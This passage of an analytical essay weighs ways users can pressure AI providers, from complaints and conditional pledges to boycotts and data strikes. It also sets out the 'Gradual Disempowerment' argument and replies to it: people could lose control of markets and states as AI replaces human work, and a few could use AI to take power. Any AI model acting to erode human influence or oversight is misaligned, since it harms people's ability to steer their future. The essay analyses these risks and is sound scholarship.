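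The advantage may not last once everyone has it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined job applications on a site for freelancers. Before AI writing tools, employers preferred applicants who tailored their letters, because the effort was a sign of a good worker. Once the tools were available, a tailored letter no longer predicted who would do the job well. Providers may likewise come to discount polished complaints, and a group that sends thousands of them could trigger the DSA's limits on unfounded complaints. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a repeatable test or a list of verified customers, should keep its value better than fluent writing.

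AI may also help a group agree on what to ask for. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads people's opinions on a disputed question, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticism. In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers did not test whether participants would then cancel a subscription or lose a day's pay to support the statement they had agreed on.

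Agents reduce the burden of joining a campaign but don't remove the free-rider problem. If an agent cut the burden in the earlier example from 1 to 0.01, joining would be worthwhile once it raised the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10. One signature in a group of 50,000 adds perhaps 0.002 points, so a purely self-interested user still wouldn't join, though someone with a slight sense of duty probably would.

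A more promising use of AI agents is the conditional pledge. Each member could authorise an agent to cancel her subscription only if 100,000 other verified members had pledged the same. Nobody would risk acting alone, and the provider could see the total growing before it lost any money. The group would have to trust whoever ran the count, and would be unwise to use an agent supplied by the company it was threatening.

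### The argument from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the question from AI companies to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as markets and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
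2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
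5. The systems affect one another. A company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If this continues in several systems at once, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and perhaps even to support themselves.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state with an AI economy to one that is funded by oil revenue and can neglect its citizens. Similarly, on a smaller scale, companies listened to platform workers and volunteer moderators when they couldn't easily replace them.

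Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that this would happen if developers could reliably and cheaply make each AI system do what its operator intends. People who own companies or hold office could then use AI to protect their interests and ask it to warn them when they were losing control. Paul Christiano gave a similar reply in 2021 to Andrew Critch's earlier version of the argument. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to take power from everyone else.

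Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the point about obedient AI. They argue that competition can push owners to hand over decisions even when each system follows instructions, since a company that keeps slow humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. The two sides disagree partly about whether owners and voters would notice this in time and coordinate to stop it. Greenblatt's reply is only partly comforting for most chatbot users, because obedient AI protects people who already own or control something. An obedient model at Anthropic or OpenAI obeys the company first, and its users have only the influence that the company, the law or their own leverage gives them.

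Evidence from AI companies partly supports the third step. Individual subscribers account for a shrinking share of revenue, and some kinds of labelling and research need fewer people. But businesses that buy AI still mostly sell to human customers, and governments can still stop a release. The last step, permanent loss of influence across society, is a prediction that current data can't test.

### Each method compared

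The ratings in the last column refer to the direction of change, not to how well the method works today.

| Method | What it depends on | Direction as AI improves | Evidence for that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals and legal complaints | A rule or law to cite, and a reviewer with power over the provider | Easier to prepare, but no more binding | Moderate on drafting; little on results against AI providers |
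| Public protest | The provider's need for approval, and complaints that people believe | Mixed: easier to organise, easier to fake and easier for a chatbot to answer | Strong experiments on persuasion, but none about a provider's own rules |
| Strikes by routine workers | The difficulty of replacing them | Weaker | Moderate: layoffs point one way, Klarna's rehiring the other |
| Refusal by specialist staff | Judgement that AI can't yet supply | Strong now, probably weaker later | Moderate on faster research; full replacement is a forecast |
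| Data strikes | The need for new human data | Weaker where a program can check answers; slower to weaken for taste and records of use | Strong for mathematics and programming; moderate elsewhere |
| Coordinated data | Members' data reaching the model and surviving its filters | Unclear | Weak: mostly theory and simulation |
| Consumer boycotts | Subscribers' share of revenue, and a usable rival | Weaker in revenue, though easier switching could help | Strong on revenue; weak on switching by agents |
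| Departure of large customers | Concentrated spending and a usable rival | Stronger for now | Strong on spending; weak on whether these customers will press for rules that users want |
| Binding contracts and votes | A right that someone outside the provider can enforce | Steady for public products, but absent for internal models unless the terms cover them | Weak: mostly legal reasoning |
| Pressure through governments and permits | The provider's need for permission, land and electricity | Stronger | Strong that officials can stop a release or a building; weak that users can steer them |
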